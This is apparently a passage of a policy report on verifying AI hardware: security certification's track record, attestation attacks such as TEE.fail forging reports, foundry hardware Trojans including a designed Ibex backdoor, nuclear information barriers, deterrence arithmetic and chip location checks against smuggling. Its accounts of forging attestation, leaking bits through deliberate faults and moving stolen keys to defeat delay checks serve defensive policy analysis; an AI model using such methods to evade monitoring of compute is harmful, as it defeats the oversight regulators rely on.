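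About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The other 41 per cent were already public, although the maker may have patched some of them in the certified version without leaving a record the researchers could see. The most common types were the same ones found in open-source software, such as programs writing past the end of a reserved area of memory.

Janovsky and colleagues then tested whether products with stricter evaluations had fewer or milder vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which would be −1 if these products always did better and 0 if there were no relationship.

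| What the evaluation examined more strictly | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with their average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| The maker's control of product versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Stricter evaluation therefore had almost no relationship with the number of vulnerabilities, and the figures of −0.02 and −0.03 could easily be due to chance. The relationship with severity is clearer, but most statisticians would call 0.35 moderate at best, though Janovsky and colleagues call it strong. It is unclear how much of this relationship the evaluations caused. Makers who pay for a strict evaluation may have been more careful to begin with, and some types of product both get stricter evaluations and have milder flaws.

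The analysis also leaves out smart cards, whose makers seldom report flaws through the public database. The researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the whole category, ROCA and one in chips used in Google's Titan security key. Smart-card chips are among the products with the highest assurance levels, and they are the most similar to the secure chips that attestation needs. There is still no statistical evidence on whether certification predicts their security.

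### Why the evaluations missed these flaws

The most common complaint is that the maker chooses and pays the laboratory. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, argue that makers will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions. In principle, a government can withdraw a careless laboratory's licence, but Murdoch and his colleagues knew of no government that had done so. Laboratories with high standards complained to them about losing business.

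Their best example is a shop terminal for entering card PINs. It had to detect attempts to add a tapping device, but criminals could defeat it with a small hole and a paperclip. Patel includes it among certified products, but Murdoch and colleagues found that it had never been through the final step of certification, a review by a government body. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it for a British banking association, but they could not find out which laboratory.

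Payment by the makers cannot be the whole explanation, because evaluators they did not pay also disappointed users. Under the American "Orange Book" criteria, which preceded Common Criteria, the National Security Agency evaluated products itself. One panellist quoted in the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) said of a common Orange Book rating that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." Users of the early schemes also complained that evaluations were too slow for the products' release cycles. Changing who pays would probably not fix these problems.

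Narrow scope explains more of the individual cases. The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect their keys, held FIPS 140 validation at Level 4, the highest, and had layers of sensors to detect anyone who opened it. But the evaluation did not include the device's banking software, which was supposed to stop any one person from extracting a key. Murdoch and colleagues describe how someone could extract the keys by combining commands the software allowed, without touching the sensors.

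A maker can also narrow the scope of an evaluation by assuming that some attacks cannot happen. Janovsky and colleagues found a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect to its local network. In another case, a certified smart card used a certified cryptographic toolbox that offered both secure and fast versions of the same functions. The toolbox's documentation made clear that the fast versions had no protection against some side-channel attacks. The card's designers used them anyway, probably by mistake, so the combination was insecure even though each certificate may have been accurate.

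Even inside the boundary, the search for flaws is limited. In the evaluations Patel describes, the laboratory looks up publicly known vulnerabilities and tests whether an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge could exploit them. If the maker has not mentioned a software library, the laboratory cannot look up its flaws. Higher certification levels assume a more capable attacker, but ROCA affected chips certified at those levels too. No procedure can guarantee finding an unknown flaw, so the result depends on the evaluator's skill and on how much time is left.

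Patches create a different problem, because the repaired version is no longer the certified one. Common Criteria lets makers add small changes to an existing certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 such updates and found little reassurance in them. One, issued three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions to keep it turned off. For several updates, the reasons for dismissing vulnerabilities as out of scope appeared only in a confidential report.

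Guerreschi and Dhawan mainly blamed interference by powerful states, but ordinary engineering mistakes are enough to explain the card and TPM failures above. A state that wanted to weaken many products at once would do better to influence the standard. Critics often point to Dual_EC_DRBG, a weak method of generating random numbers that became an official standard. A module that correctly implemented a weak standard would pass an honest laboratory's tests, so stricter laboratories would not solve the problem. Governments can also damage a scheme through neglect. Murdoch and colleagues thought that the British agency responsible for Common Criteria had little interest in stopping makers from misusing its name.

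### What the known failures leave out

Researchers publish the flaws they find in certified products, while the flaws that laboratories find usually stay confidential. Patel's examples suggest that laboratories find many. For example, a maker claims twelve encryption options but the evaluator finds nine, a device accepts an outdated protocol it should refuse, or a security setting disappears when the evaluator restarts the machine. The maker then has to correct the product or withdraw the claim before getting a certificate. Patel worked at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and does not estimate how often this happens, but any fair assessment of certification would have to count these corrections as successes.

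Uncertified products may also be less secure than certified ones. In 2012, two research teams broke tens of thousands of keys on the public internet, typically from routers and firewalls whose random number generators had never been evaluated. The 184 broken Taiwanese keys seem a modest failure in comparison. Some flaws in certified chips are also hard to exploit. An attacker needs physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill to use EUCLEAK, which suggests that easier attacks were blocked.

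Certification documents are useful even when the certified product turns out to be flawed. The researchers who attacked the Titan key took between half a day and a day to identify other cards with the same weakness from public certification reports. Janovsky and colleagues repeated the search with their software in 15 minutes and found 15 more certificates that referred to the vulnerable library. The software also linked 16 certificates directly to the ROCA flaw and found 119 others that referred to those 16. This improves accountability because owners can learn that they are affected without waiting for the maker to tell them.

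Outsiders can check what a certificate covers only if the evaluation reports are public. Murdoch and colleagues describe disputes in which banks cited certification as evidence that a customer must have been careless or dishonest. The banks refused to disclose the reports, so the customer's expert could not check whether the evaluation had covered the part that might have failed. After an accident, an AI company could also cite a certificate and withhold the report.

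There is also evidence that small systems can reach much higher assurance. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, have formally verified it, meaning they have proved mathematically that its code does what its specification requires. The highest levels of Common Criteria require a formal treatment of the specification but, according to earlier work cited by Janovsky and colleagues, not formal verification of the program itself. A proof still depends on the specification being right and on the processor working as described. Verifying seL4 was also practical mainly because the kernel is small, and the software on an AI server is many times larger.

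### What the record implies for AI servers

AI servers have most of the features that made past certificates unreliable. They combine parts from many suppliers, and each part has its own firmware, which its supplier updates often. Suppose a server has 20 such parts, each part gets an update every three months, and a certification body takes two months to assess each update. If the operator installed updates immediately, about 13 parts would be running uncertified firmware on average. If each assessment took as long as that of the Intel module in NIST's queue, a newer update would be out before the certificate arrived.

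One alternative is to certify the process that produces the updates and evaluate a sample of the results. Another is to certify a small core that rarely changes and accept that the rest will keep changing. Patel concludes that no scheme yet has a workable version of either. Learned models pose a more fundamental problem, because a laboratory tests a product against a list of claims, and nobody can list everything a model should do.

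Attestation can help with one of the oldest gaps in security certification. A 1970 report for the US Defense Department, which Murdoch and colleagues use as their benchmark, recommended certifying the design, certifying each installation, and recertifying at intervals afterwards. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 cover only the design. Patel's most important recommendation to makers is to provide a command that reports whether a device is still in its evaluated configuration. An attested server can already report this for the parts it measures.

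But someone still has to evaluate the chip that signs the report. Relying on a small certified core is the most promising plan for AI hardware, but the record of past certificates is most worrying for components like this. The Taiwanese cards, the chips affected by ROCA and the TPMs in 2019 and 2024 were all small, specialised devices whose makers had sought certification for exactly this kind of work. Some had passed evaluations far stricter than any that a whole AI server is likely to undergo.

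A verifier should therefore plan for a certified root of trust to fail. One precaution is Apple's rule that critical components in its private cloud need roots of trust from two independent vendors. This works only if the vendors do not share a library, as the two certified chips in the ROCA case did. A public list of components would let a verifier check for shared libraries in advance. The verifier also needs a way to replace keys quickly. Estonia could repair hundreds of thousands of cards without reissuing them because its engineers found a software workaround. If the flaw were in a chip's read-only start-up code, the operator might have to replace the chip.

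## Can the hardware be trusted by someone who does not own it?

A certified security device usually protects its owner. A bank that stores its cryptographic keys in one will lock it in a guarded room, because the bank would lose if a thief opened it. In an AI audit, the owner is the party that might tamper with the hardware. The owner may keep the chips in its own building for years, with engineers, laboratory equipment and spare chips to practise attacks on, while the verifier sees them on a few inspection days or not at all.

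An owner who wants to deceive the verifier can attack a chip that was secure when delivered. An owner with influence over the supply chain, such as a government, can also arrange for the chip to be insecure from the start.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server and a device that costs under $1,000 to build, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The researchers extracted secret keys from the processors' trusted execution environments, including the keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, they could forge reports that would pass every cryptographic check.

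The attack also undermined Nvidia's attestation, although the stolen keys came from the processors. A GPU's report means little without a genuine report from the processor. An operator who forges the processor's report can run AI work without protection and still appear to comply. In the earlier example of a regulator checking a company's server, the company could have reported the hash of the tested weights while serving a different model.

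Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 among the affected products. Two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had already worked on the third generation. Intel replied that the new research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD took the same view.

That position is consistent with what the makers advertise. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, the technology is supposed to protect data even when an attacker fully controls the system's software. Most cloud customers worry about hackers and rogue administrators, and they can expect the cloud company's guards to keep strangers away from the hardware. An auditor investigating the cloud company itself cannot rely on those guards, because the company employs them.

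### What "out of scope" means for a certificate

A threat model describes the attackers and attacks that a designer undertakes to resist. A certificate can be accurate even if the product is vulnerable to attacks outside its threat model. For example, if a laboratory evaluates a processor on the assumption that the operator keeps unauthorised people away from the server, someone with physical access could still steal the attestation key. A regulator who looked only at the product's name and assurance level would not know that the certificate excludes this attack.

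To certify audit hardware, evaluators would have to assume that the attacker owns the machine, can open it, and has a stated amount of time and money. They already make assumptions like this for small devices such as the IBM 4758, which has layers of sensors, but a server has many more parts and places to attack. The certificate would also be more useful if it gave the cost of the cheapest known attack, since a regulator can learn more from a figure such as "under $1,000" than from an assurance level.

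A verifier can limit the damage from stolen keys without waiting for new chips by keeping a list of declared machines and accepting reports only from their keys. If inspectors or cameras had watched those machines since they left the manufacturer, a key stolen from another server would be useless.

### Altered tools and altered chips

Guarding a machine after delivery doesn't help if someone altered the chip while making it. The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a software version of this problem in a 1984 lecture. He showed how a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, could secretly add a backdoor whenever it compiled a login program. It could also recognise its own source code and add the same malicious code to every new copy of itself. The attacker could then delete the malicious code from the source, and someone who read every line would find nothing wrong.

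David Wheeler later developed a check that uses a second compiler from an unrelated author. The person running the check compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always produces the same output from the same input, the final file should match the suspect compiler's executable bit for bit. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to escape detection.

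Nobody can compare two physical chips bit for bit, so an inspector has to look at them. Most chip design companies send their design files to a separate factory, called a foundry. Someone who intercepts the files or works at the foundry could make a small malicious change, known as a hardware Trojan. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary testing can miss a Trojan that stays inactive until a rare event triggers it, and that no software update can remove it.

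Some alterations do not change the chip's layout. Factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that changing the dopants could turn an ordinary circuit into a Trojan. The change adds no components, and Cankaya describes it as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In 2014, Sugawara and colleagues found a way to make dopants visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that doing this evenly across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

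Changes to the layout are easier to see. *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes how Endres Puschner and colleagues compared four chips with their design files in 2023. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, labelled by size from 90 nanometres down to 28. The team could not alter finished chips, so one member changed the design files. The others had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were. They took several thousand electron microscope images and used software to compare each standard cell (a small block of transistors that performs one logical operation) with the design.

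The software found 37 of the 40 changes. It also flagged about 500 unaltered cells, out of more than 1.5 million. All three changes it missed were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

The result is less reassuring for the newest chip than for the set as a whole. In 24 of the 40 cases, six on each chip, the change swapped one standard cell for another, and on the 28-nanometre chip the software found only three of the six. Dorschel and colleagues analysed the same images again with a different method. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, small metal connections that show up as bright dots, and averaged many copies of the same cell to remove noise. The two methods gave these results for the 24 swaps:

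| Chip generation | Swaps found, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Swaps found, 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The many false alarms at 65 nanometres came from bright specks that the software misclassified as vias. The older method did not have this problem, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both. Analysing the 28-nanometre chip took about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of human review.

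The new method's perfect score depends on which cells the 2023 team happened to swap. Dorschel and colleagues also looked for swaps that no inspector could detect from such images. In three of the four chips, they found cells with different functions whose vias were in identical positions. Many of these pairs are logical opposites, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they match. Sharper images of the same layer would not reveal these swaps, because the vias do not differ.

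The team used only such swaps to design a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor core. The backdoor bypassed the checks separating ordinary programs from privileged ones. The team did not manufacture the altered chip. The experiment matters for AI verification because OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, uses Ibex. Inspecting the public Ibex design would not reveal a swap made at the foundry.

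Designers can prevent this kind of swap by leaving out cells that look alike. Nine types of cell made up the five indistinguishable pairs on the 28-nanometre chip. When the team redesigned the chip without them, its area grew by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the nine, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. A certification body could require designers to leave out such cells, and would have to analyse each foundry's set of cells only once. This would not help with chips already made.

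Microscope inspection also destroys the chip, so inspectors can only check a sample. If the attacker altered the masks (the stencils a foundry uses to print chips), every chip made from them has the same flaw, so a few samples are enough. If a foundry altered only some of the chips for one customer, inspectors would have to draw a random sample from that customer's delivery, and the sampling formula for training records would apply.

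Large chips are also harder to inspect. The 2023 software raised about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms for people to review. Leading AI accelerators also have features much smaller than 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to tell apart as they shrink. Inspection therefore looks more practical for a small, separate security chip from an older manufacturing generation than for the accelerator itself.

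Even then, the inspectors would have to assume that the original design contained nothing malicious and that the attacker could only swap cells from the foundry's standard set. Dorschel and colleagues think no defence is practical against an attacker without such limits.

### Thirty years of nuclear verification

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since about 1990. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it. The warhead's radiation can show this, but it also reveals design secrets. Researchers have therefore tried to build an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation and displays only "pass" or "fail".

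The host country must be sure that the device does not leak its secrets. The inspector must be sure that the host has not hidden a switch in it that produces a false "pass". Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, combines the two demands: the equipment must do what the parties agreed and nothing more. (Specialists call the host's check "certification", although no independent body need take part.)

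Showing that a device does nothing more than it should is the hard part. A test can show that the device gives the right answer for a given object, but no practical number of tests can rule out a secret signal that makes it give a wrong one. Brotz, who works at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, proposes comparing each stage of development with the one before, from the agreed requirements to the circuit diagram, the layout and the finished board. Some comparisons can be exact, such as checking the hash of the installed software. Others require deciding whether two different descriptions specify the same behavior, and in many cases the tools for this are still being researched or do not exist.

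Brotz also has a useful rule that a device counts as the equipment of whoever last had sole control of it, even if that party bought it from an ordinary shop. By this rule, an Nvidia accelerator counts as the AI company's own equipment once the company has had sole control of it, even if Nvidia is independent of the company.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews almost thirty years of information barriers and finds none that had become widely accepted. Most of the projects aimed for simplicity, but few achieved it. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser's own team built a prototype in 2015 that ran Linux on a modern processor and included parts whose designs the manufacturers kept secret.

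The researchers then used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have photographed and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. A chip this limited has little room for hidden functions. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a backdoor in it to defeat an inspection system that did not yet exist.

The device counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 energy bands. It compares the count in each band, M, with the count from a trusted reference warhead, T:

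χ² = sum over the 12 bands of (M − T)² / T

If the reference has 20,000 counts in one band and the object has 20,200, that band adds 2 to the total. If the object has 21,000, the band adds 50. The object passes if the total is below a limit the two countries have negotiated. Kütt and Glaser showed that the device can do this calculation by testing it on weak laboratory sources, but they have not shown that any government would allow its use on a warhead.

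The equipment that states have accepted is also simple. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors used basic neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. In 2023, Sandia was still developing a more flexible information barrier (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023, *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*). In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) proposed replacing trusted electronics with a passive material that records the radiation.

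The nuclear record is a discouraging precedent for a jointly trusted AI accelerator. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because information barriers never had a commercial market, while many customers will pay for chips they can trust. But the record is still a good reason to give any jointly trusted device as little to do as possible. Calculating a hash, for example, takes only a simple circuit, whereas running a modern language model takes far more than a 6502.

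### Open designs, seals and inspectors

One option is to make the root of trust easier to inspect. According to Ansari, FlexHEG's designers recommended an open-source design, either OpenTitan or Caliptra, for the processor that would monitor each accelerator. A certification body from any country can study the logic of an open design and publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Outsiders would then depend less on the maker's account of its own chip. Such dependence was a weakness in the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

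The verifier still has to establish that the chip in the machine matches the published design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an open research problem, along with developing thoroughly reviewed open designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and tamper protection. Chip companies would then have to build those designs into leading accelerators. Baker and colleagues also count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for any check that relies on features inside the chip.

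An open design does not stop the owner from extracting the secret key, so the chip also needs an enclosure that shows signs of tampering. This could include seals, cameras and physically unclonable functions, which are circuits that turn tiny accidental differences between chips into a fingerprint that even the manufacturer should find hard to copy. Ansari notes that these circuits need more research before anyone relies on them to identify AI chips. Cankaya thinks full protection against a highly capable attacker whose methods are unknown is unlikely soon, if ever.

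People would therefore have to guard the machines. In Cankaya's plan, monitors continuously record who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and inspectors examine a random sample of the equipment. The operator could require inspection teams with members from different backgrounds, who would watch one another for spying. Guarding the machines in this way would make an attack like TEE.fail much harder, since the attacker needs time alone with the server. But guards cannot see inside a chip, so they would not notice an alteration made at the foundry.

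### Separate chips for each side

Cankaya would avoid the problem by having no chip that both sides must trust. Each side would rely only on processors made and assembled in its own country, and would distrust all others even after inspecting them. The two sides would jointly inspect only simple parts with no computing logic, such as optical splitters, one-way links and enclosures. A splitter can be just two strands of glass fused together. If an inspector wanted to cut one open in a laboratory, the operator could replace it on the spot.

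The network taps that hash a data centre's traffic would work this way. The operator recalculates every hash from the verifier's tap, but the tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes in batches or at random times. Because the verifier might suspect the operator of changing the hashes along the way, a second splitter returns the outgoing signal to the verifier's tap, which checks it against what it sent.

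Each side uses the strategy Wheeler used with compilers. A false answer from one device can go undetected only if another device, built by someone with opposite interests, gives the same false answer.

A malicious device could also use the comparison to leak information. A disagreement blocks the verdict, so the device could disagree on purpose as a signal. Each such fault can reveal one bit, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a maximum rate of faults. Twenty faults a year would reveal about as much as two or three letters of text.

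A country also needs its own chips to take part on these terms. As of 2023, according to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production of advanced processors. A hashing device could use much older technology, but a country without any chip factories would have to rely on an ally's. The computers that repeat AI calculations need to be more powerful, although untrusted accelerators could do most of that work.

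The devices must also differ from one another. An earlier design called SAFER PATH proposed comparing the outputs of many untrusted processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip. A flaw in the core's design would have affected all 30, much as the ROCA flaw in a shared software library affected the certified chips that used it.

The two approaches overlap more than Cankaya's advice to avoid jointly trusted processors suggests. Both need guards and inspections, and each side could use an open design for its own chips. They disagree about whether a state could ever verify that a complex chip made by a rival is trustworthy. On present evidence it could not, because microscope inspection cannot rule out everything a hostile foundry might do, and the nuclear researchers never solved the problem for much simpler devices. The case for separate chips is therefore stronger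 between rival states, although Cankaya's system is still a draft. Baker and colleagues suggest combining several independent layers of verification, partly because on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

### A company, a criminal group and a state

The best choice also depends on the adversary. Suppose a national regulator suspects a company of breaking the rules. The company could easily afford an attack like TEE.fail, but employees would have to carry it out, and any of them might report it. Inspectors with legal powers could arrive without warning. If an independent manufacturer made the chips, the company would also have trouble altering them before delivery. Existing attestation may be adequate here when combined with seals, surprise visits and a list of declared machines.

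The case for trusting the hardware is weaker if the company being checked designs its own chips, as Google does with its TPUs, because that company then designs the root of trust as well as running the servers. A regulator would need an independent body to examine the chip's design and how the factory creates its keys, or would have to rely on monitoring from outside the chip.

A criminal group is more likely to want to steal a model's weights or users' data than to deceive an auditor. Confidential computing was designed to resist break-ins over the internet, but the danger is greater if the group can bribe a technician or run a hosting business. A customer who releases a decryption key after seeing a forged report would be giving the group the data. It may be safest for customers to send valuable models only to data centres with known owners and good physical security, regardless of the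 report.

A state may control the operator, the guards and the local chip industry. It can also buy copies of the monitoring equipment, practise attacks on them in secret, and use an attack on the real system only after it works reliably. Cankaya proposes making the attacker defeat several devices at once. The attacker would have to make the monitor produce false hashes that still passed the check when the verifier later asked for the underlying data. If the attacker just switched the monitor off, the verifier would notice the missing hashes.

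No product meets that standard today. Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and attestation that can resist a state with physical access, and would therefore settle for tamper-evident hardware.

### When the risk of being caught is enough

A verifier can accept imperfect hardware if the other side would suffer enough from being caught. Cankaya takes this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied what they call covert adversaries, parties that will cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. Such a party is deterred if:

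chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose five times as much from being caught as it could gain from cheating, it would break even at a 20 per cent chance of detection. If 0.1 per cent of its records are false, a verifier would need about 224 random checks to reach that chance under the sampling formula, and about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent.

An attacker who must stay hidden cannot keep trying until something works, because one failed attempt may expose the attacker. This favours the verifier, who can add independent checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk, even if a determined attacker could defeat each check separately.

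The condition does not protect against everyone. A criminal group outside any agreement may have little to lose from exposure. A state might also value a secret training run more than it feared any response from its rivals, in which case even certain detection would not deter it. Verification would then be useful only if it gave others enough warning to stop the run or limit the harm.

Deterrence also weakens if a cheating state can blame a malfunction. A failed check does not show whether somebody tampered with a record or a stray particle flipped a bit in memory. If a state expects the others to dismiss half of all genuine detections as malfunctions, the verifier needs a 40 per cent chance of detection to deter it as much as a 20 per cent chance otherwise would. That would take about 511 checks instead of 224.

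The parties can reduce the ambiguity by measuring how often honest systems fail. Suppose one check in 100,000 fails by accident and the verifier makes 1,000 checks a day. The verifier should then expect between three and four accidental failures a year. Ten failures in one year would be suspicious, because accidents alone would cause that many only about once in 230 years. This assumes faults are independent, but one bad batch of components could cause ten failures in a week. A careful cheat could also keep its violations within the expected number.

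Statistics can therefore justify an investigation but cannot settle who was at fault. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps. Each step would require the operator to disclose more, and the last would end with a finding of either error or intent. Cankaya leaves the details open, partly because they are political, and warns against escalating a dispute over ambiguous technical evidence, citing the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

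## What has checking the location of chips shown in practice?

Smugglers are much like the covert adversaries in Cankaya's argument, because they cheat only when they expect not to be caught. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips since 2022, yet C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China. Lawmakers therefore want companies to be able to show where exported chips are. Checking chips' location is the closest low-level verification has come to a real trial in AI policy, although it tests only the simplest of the claims an outsider may want checked.

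Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

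Nobody knows how many export-restricted chips have been diverted to China. Epoch AI, a research organisation, makes two estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and one from evidence of their resale in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, Epoch estimates that these chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. But Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was negligible compared with the capacity China already has, according to the news site Infobae.

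### How a delay limits a distance

The method needs a landmark server, a computer whose position the verifier knows. The server sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs and returns. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time t between the challenge and the answer limits the distance d to the chip:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here v is the speed of the signal, and dividing by 2 accounts for the round trip. Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away.

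A verifier who suspects the owner of building a special link should use a higher speed, because radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km a second. The limits are then half as large again:

| Round trip | Greatest distance through ordinary fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
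| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or anywhere further north in China, whatever link the owner has built. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. Even a chip that responds to a server there within 2 milliseconds could be in China.

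Network delays can only make a chip look further away than it is. The time the chip takes to sign its reply has the same effect, and 5 milliseconds of signing would add 500 km to the maximum distance calculated for fibre. An honest owner may therefore fail a check on a congested network, but can try again and submit the shortest time. Repeating the check does not help a smuggler, because a chip in Shenzhen cannot answer a server in Singapore faster than light could make the round trip.

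*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) divides location methods into three types: those in which the device reports its own position, those that use the structure of the network, and those that use delays. Satellite positioning, the familiar example of the first type, suits data centres badly because the signals often cannot get through the walls and an attacker can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Delays give a much less precise position, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers them hard to fake and precise enough for export controls. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security recommended that owners be able to prove only that a chip is not in China, without proving its exact position (CNAS, 2025). Locating a chip to within 1,000 km is often enough to show that it is outside China.

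The weak point is the chip's key, because an owner who extracts it can put it on a cheap computer in Malaysia, which will answer every challenge on time while the chip works in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

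Even with a sound key, the check proves only that the chip was near the server when it answered. It doesn't show who was using the chip or what for. As IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out, it also reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, since chips have to be running and connected to answer.

For the same reason, the method will rarely find a smuggled chip directly. A smuggler can keep the chip offline or block the challenges, and the verifier then learns only that a chip has stopped responding. Broken chips also stop responding. If 2 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 chips fail each year, a smuggler could claim that the missing chips were among the 2,000 that broke. The verifier would need another rule, such as making owners hand in broken chips, to tell smuggled chips from broken ones.

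### What the checks cost

IAPS estimates that a scheme using only software would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. This is hard to reconcile with another IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimate of less than $1 million is more plausible if the verifier uses existing servers, as a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 did with Google's cloud.

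Either figure is small compared with the value of the chips. For 100,000 chips, $12.5 million a year is $125 per chip per year. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese research buyers in one recent period were worth $1.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware, or about $30,000 each.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the available options in September 2026. It found signal-based checks the cheapest, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review also considered them the hardest to evade. IAPS would still combine them with other methods, starting with delay checks and following up anything odd with a video inspection or a site visit. Video costs less than a visit, but the chips' owner could stage it or generate it with AI.

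### The bill and Nvidia's tool

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties followed with their own version on 15 May. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks on exported AI chips.

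Lawmakers soon made it more flexible. A redraft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), names four ways to comply:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certifications by an American company that keeps continuous, secure control of the chips
- checks that measure the delay to a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Commerce Secretary finds can verify location with significant confidence

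The redraft also extended the deadline to a year and stated that the act does not direct the department to require location hardware on the chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's text, quoted at length in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), still lists inspections and delay checks as alternatives. The Commerce Department chooses between them, so it could comply with the act without requiring any technical check.

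In December 2025, Nvidia demonstrated its own location software, which uses a chip's confidential-computing features and estimates its location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The company made the software generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA (2026) introduced it as a tool for fleet "visibility and optimization", so customers would install it mainly to keep expensive machines running well.

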